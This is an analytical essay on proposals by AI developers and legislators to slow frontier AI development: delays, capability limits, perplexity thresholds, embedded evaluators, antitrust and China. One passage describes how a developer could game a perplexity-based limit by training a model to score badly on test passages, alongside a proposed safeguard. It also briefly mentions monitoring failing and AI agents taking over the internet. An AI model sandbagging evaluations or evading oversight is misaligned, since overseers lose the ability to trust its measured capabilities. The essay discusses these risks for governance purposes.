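Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He called the delay in training "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

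OpenAI made its own proposals the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin, the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

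### Words, costs and evidence

An announcement is more convincing if a developer secretly planning to race would be unwilling to make it. Suppose a rival seems equally likely to be sincere or bluffing. If every sincere developer would endorse a slowdown and 90 percent of bluffers would too, an endorsement raises the chance that the rival is sincere only from 50 to 53 percent. If 80 percent of sincere developers would accept a delay that set them back, and only 20 percent of bluffers would, accepting it raises the chance to 80 percent, but only if other developers can tell that the delay is real.

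| Act | What it cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a slower pace on 12 September | Almost nothing | Only that the leaders said it |
| OpenAI decides not to go public in 2026 | Money it could have raised from new shareholders | Whether it goes public, but not its reasons |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | A real competitive cost, by its own account | Little, without access to its computers |
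| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Several weeks of sales | That the model didn't come out |
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers | Work on new features | Little, without access to its staff |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks on its next model | Little, unless evaluators can see when training starts |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Two weeks of research help from each new leading model | Little, unless evaluators can see how researchers use the model |
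| Anthropic pauses general releases | Sales of new models | Whether new models come out |
| Anthropic admits evaluators | Some secrecy, and the risk of embarrassing findings | What the evaluators are free to publish |

The actions that matter most for safety are the hardest to check. Anyone can see whether a product is on sale, but a developer can keep improving an unreleased model and use it to build the next one. OpenAI's decision about its shares is public, but the company may have had several motives for it. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company.

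A developer's sacrifice may also do little to slow down AI. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues, though he thinks this figure is a little too low. In the same model, if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout, it would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

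Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, gives these figures as medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's own model of how AI speeds up research. Comparing the steps is more useful than the figures themselves. Starting one training run late delays a product, but waiting before using each new model for research interrupts the process that Lifland and Amodei both worry about most, in which AI speeds up research.

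### What should a limit measure?

OpenAI had asked for common measurements in September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Two months later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

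(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. They multiply to 1/64, so its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

The measure takes few resources to compute and produces a single number, and OpenAI has published its scores. Constantin reports that the company calls the measure the "closest approximation of model IQ". But developers can compare scores only if they test their models on the same text and count words the same way. A model can also become much more capable without predicting text any better, for instance if its developer gives it better tools or more time to work on a problem.

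A limit would give developers a reason to look less capable. A developer close to the limit might deliberately lower its score by training a model to predict the test passages badly. This would be harder if an outside evaluator had a secret set of passages and access to the original model.

Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity doesn't measure that, so someone would have to work out the perplexity score at which monitoring starts to fail. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when they knew only a range for the danger point, and developers may not even know the range. Developers could still coordinate on an agreed number, as long as exceeding it brought a penalty.

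Amodei and Lifland would each limit something else.

| What the limit applies to | Who favours it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How well a model predicts text | OpenAI | It misses other sources of ability, and developers could manipulate it |
| Dangerous capabilities, unless safety has kept up | Amodei | Someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Computing power spent on AI research | Lifland | Better methods get more out of the same computers |

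Lifland sees no way to avoid disputed judgements about which models are too dangerous, because researchers know so little about how to measure the risk. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. A cap on computing power leaves less to argue about, because computing power is easier to measure than safety. But the cap applies however careful a developer is, so a developer that improves its safeguards is not allowed any more computing power.

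### The lawsuit and the exemption

Six days after the September announcements, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California. They hope to represent all other paying subscribers in the country, AP reports. They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. They also cite the July petition as a sign that the coordination began months earlier.

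The plaintiffs object to companies replacing their own individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. By that standard, Anthropic's steps of 30 November are the safest kind because Anthropic took them alone, but they also give rivals the least assurance because Anthropic can end them whenever it likes.

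*Coordinated Pausing*, the paper by Alaga and Schuett that Felstead draws on, describes four versions of a joint pause: developers can pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, submit to a single auditor, or obey a law that requires a pause. So far, they have tried only the voluntary version. The agreement and the shared auditor would bind them more firmly but also look more like the arrangement in the lawsuit. A law would avoid that problem, but developers can't pass one.

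The companies disagree about how much the legal risk should hold them back. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before it started reassuring people. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition.

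Hawley's worry is reasonable, since developers that discuss how fast to improve their models could also discuss how much to charge for them. A narrow exemption could cover the exchange of test results and accident reports, which benefits the public most and does the least harm to competition. But it would not cover a joint limit on speed, so the main legal problem would remain.

### Investors and the White House

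Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent when it announced its delay, less than two weeks after it raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. In the LessWrong essay's hypothetical, by contrast, a serious pause would cost Anthropic perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day. One day's trading is weak evidence, and the price may have moved for other reasons. Shareholders may also have decided that six weeks would do little harm to profits, or that stricter rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more.

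President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, AP reports. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why companies would want rules that could bankrupt them. His administration wants American developers to outpace Chinese ones. But the White House accord that six companies signed later that month favoured embedded evaluators across the industry, according to Amodei, and the administration took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The administration has therefore supported monitoring AI development without agreeing to slow it down.

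### Rivals outside the agreement

Amodei accepts that US developers can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they go further, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead. He says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but the extra safety research he hopes for would take a year or two. Even a 12-month lead is too short for two years of research, so his plan needs either an agreement with China or something that slows Chinese developers down. To slow them down, he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which deal with computer chips.

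Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research in the United States as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would restart the research, but proceed as slowly as the United States could without losing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the two countries, that would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because neither country trusts the other.

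Open-weight models are another gap, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, copy and change it, and a later agreement can't recall the copies. The AI Daily Brief reports that just before the July petition, nearly every major technology company signed a letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic did not sign. A limit on the leading developers would slow down open models only if those models depend on copying the leaders, and it might give open models time to catch up.

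### Protection, half-measures or surrender?

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favor. Others suspected the same because of the timing of Anthropic's June report and the cost of the proposed rules. A company worth more than $1 trillion can easily afford to host a team of evaluators, but a new competitor may find it much harder.

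Anthropic has since done some of what Sacks asked, though on a small scale. Parts of Amodei's plan would also be strange choices for a company that mainly wanted protection. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obey the new rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. But a company can have mixed motives, and rules that make AI safer could still protect the companies that proposed them, depending on details such as whether small developers have to meet the same requirements.

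Mowshowitz and Lifland make nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic is doing far too little. Amodei says Anthropic creates a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices are possible and pushing others to match them. He admits that this works best when the company is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate.

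Anthropic's own pace supports the complaint. The evaluation group METR, which had access to the company's internal data and staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the six-week delay stopped all progress, which it doesn't, Anthropic would still achieve in a year what would have taken about 21 months at the old speed.

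Other critics think slowing down is itself dangerous. On 12 September, Sacks promoted the argument that adversaries without such worries would catch up, and Berkowitz saw no similar change of heart in China. Slower progress also delays medical advances. Amodei, who wants to slow down, has said that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Altman and Brockman add that competition between developers gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A joint limit could weaken that competition.

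How much these drawbacks matter depends on how long the slowdown lasts and what developers do with the time. If researchers can make powerful AI safe within a year or two, as Amodei hopes, the delay is short and might be only slightly longer than the lead over China. If it takes many years, the harm to patients and the risk of losing the lead are much greater, but so is the danger of going ahead without a slowdown.

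### Inspectors, a shared measure and a legal floor

Some supporters and critics of Anthropic's plan agree on the first practical step. Lifland supports compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, although he thinks the rest of the plan is too weak. Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Access allowed METR to estimate how Anthropic's internal pace had changed, which nobody could have worked out from the company's product releases.

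Access let METR report that Anthropic was speeding up, but METR had no agreed limit to compare its estimate with and no power to slow the company down. With a shared measure, such a report would be evidence of whether a developer had kept an agreement. The measure would work best if evaluators used it at every leading developer, so that none could gain by opting out.

A law could provide the power that evaluators lack. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that requiring companies to publish their safety practices was no longer enough. It also opposed letting Congress override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals. Amodei now wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI proposed combining collective action among developers with government measures that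 change their incentives.

Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
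|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a legal speed limit, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which means by September 2027 at the latest, about ten months before the measures would start. Until they did, any limit would depend on the developers themselves.

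### How stable is the slowdown?

The theory of repeated games gives some reasons to hope that AI developers can cooperate. The few at the front release models every few weeks or months, so each can respond quickly to a rival's product. Their leaders have also said publicly that they would prefer a slower pace.

But they haven't agreed on what each of them must do. Google DeepMind's four releases may have been safe, and nobody can call them a breach, because the September endorsements set no limit. Even with a limit, developers would be slow to learn of cheating inside a company. In the earlier calculation, if a breach took four rounds to detect, cooperation could survive only if the chance of a decisive finish was at most about 7 percent per round. The employees who signed the July petition thought their companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make such a finish much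 more likely.

A developer that abandons a joint slowdown also faces no penalty, except through the clauses in other companies' safety rules. If one developer drops its safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, and Anthropic's duty to delay ends once it has lost its lead. These clauses give a developer some reason to be careful, because carelessness could allow its rivals to speed up. But if the rivals did so, they would put the public in more danger, and the developer that cheated first might still be ahead.
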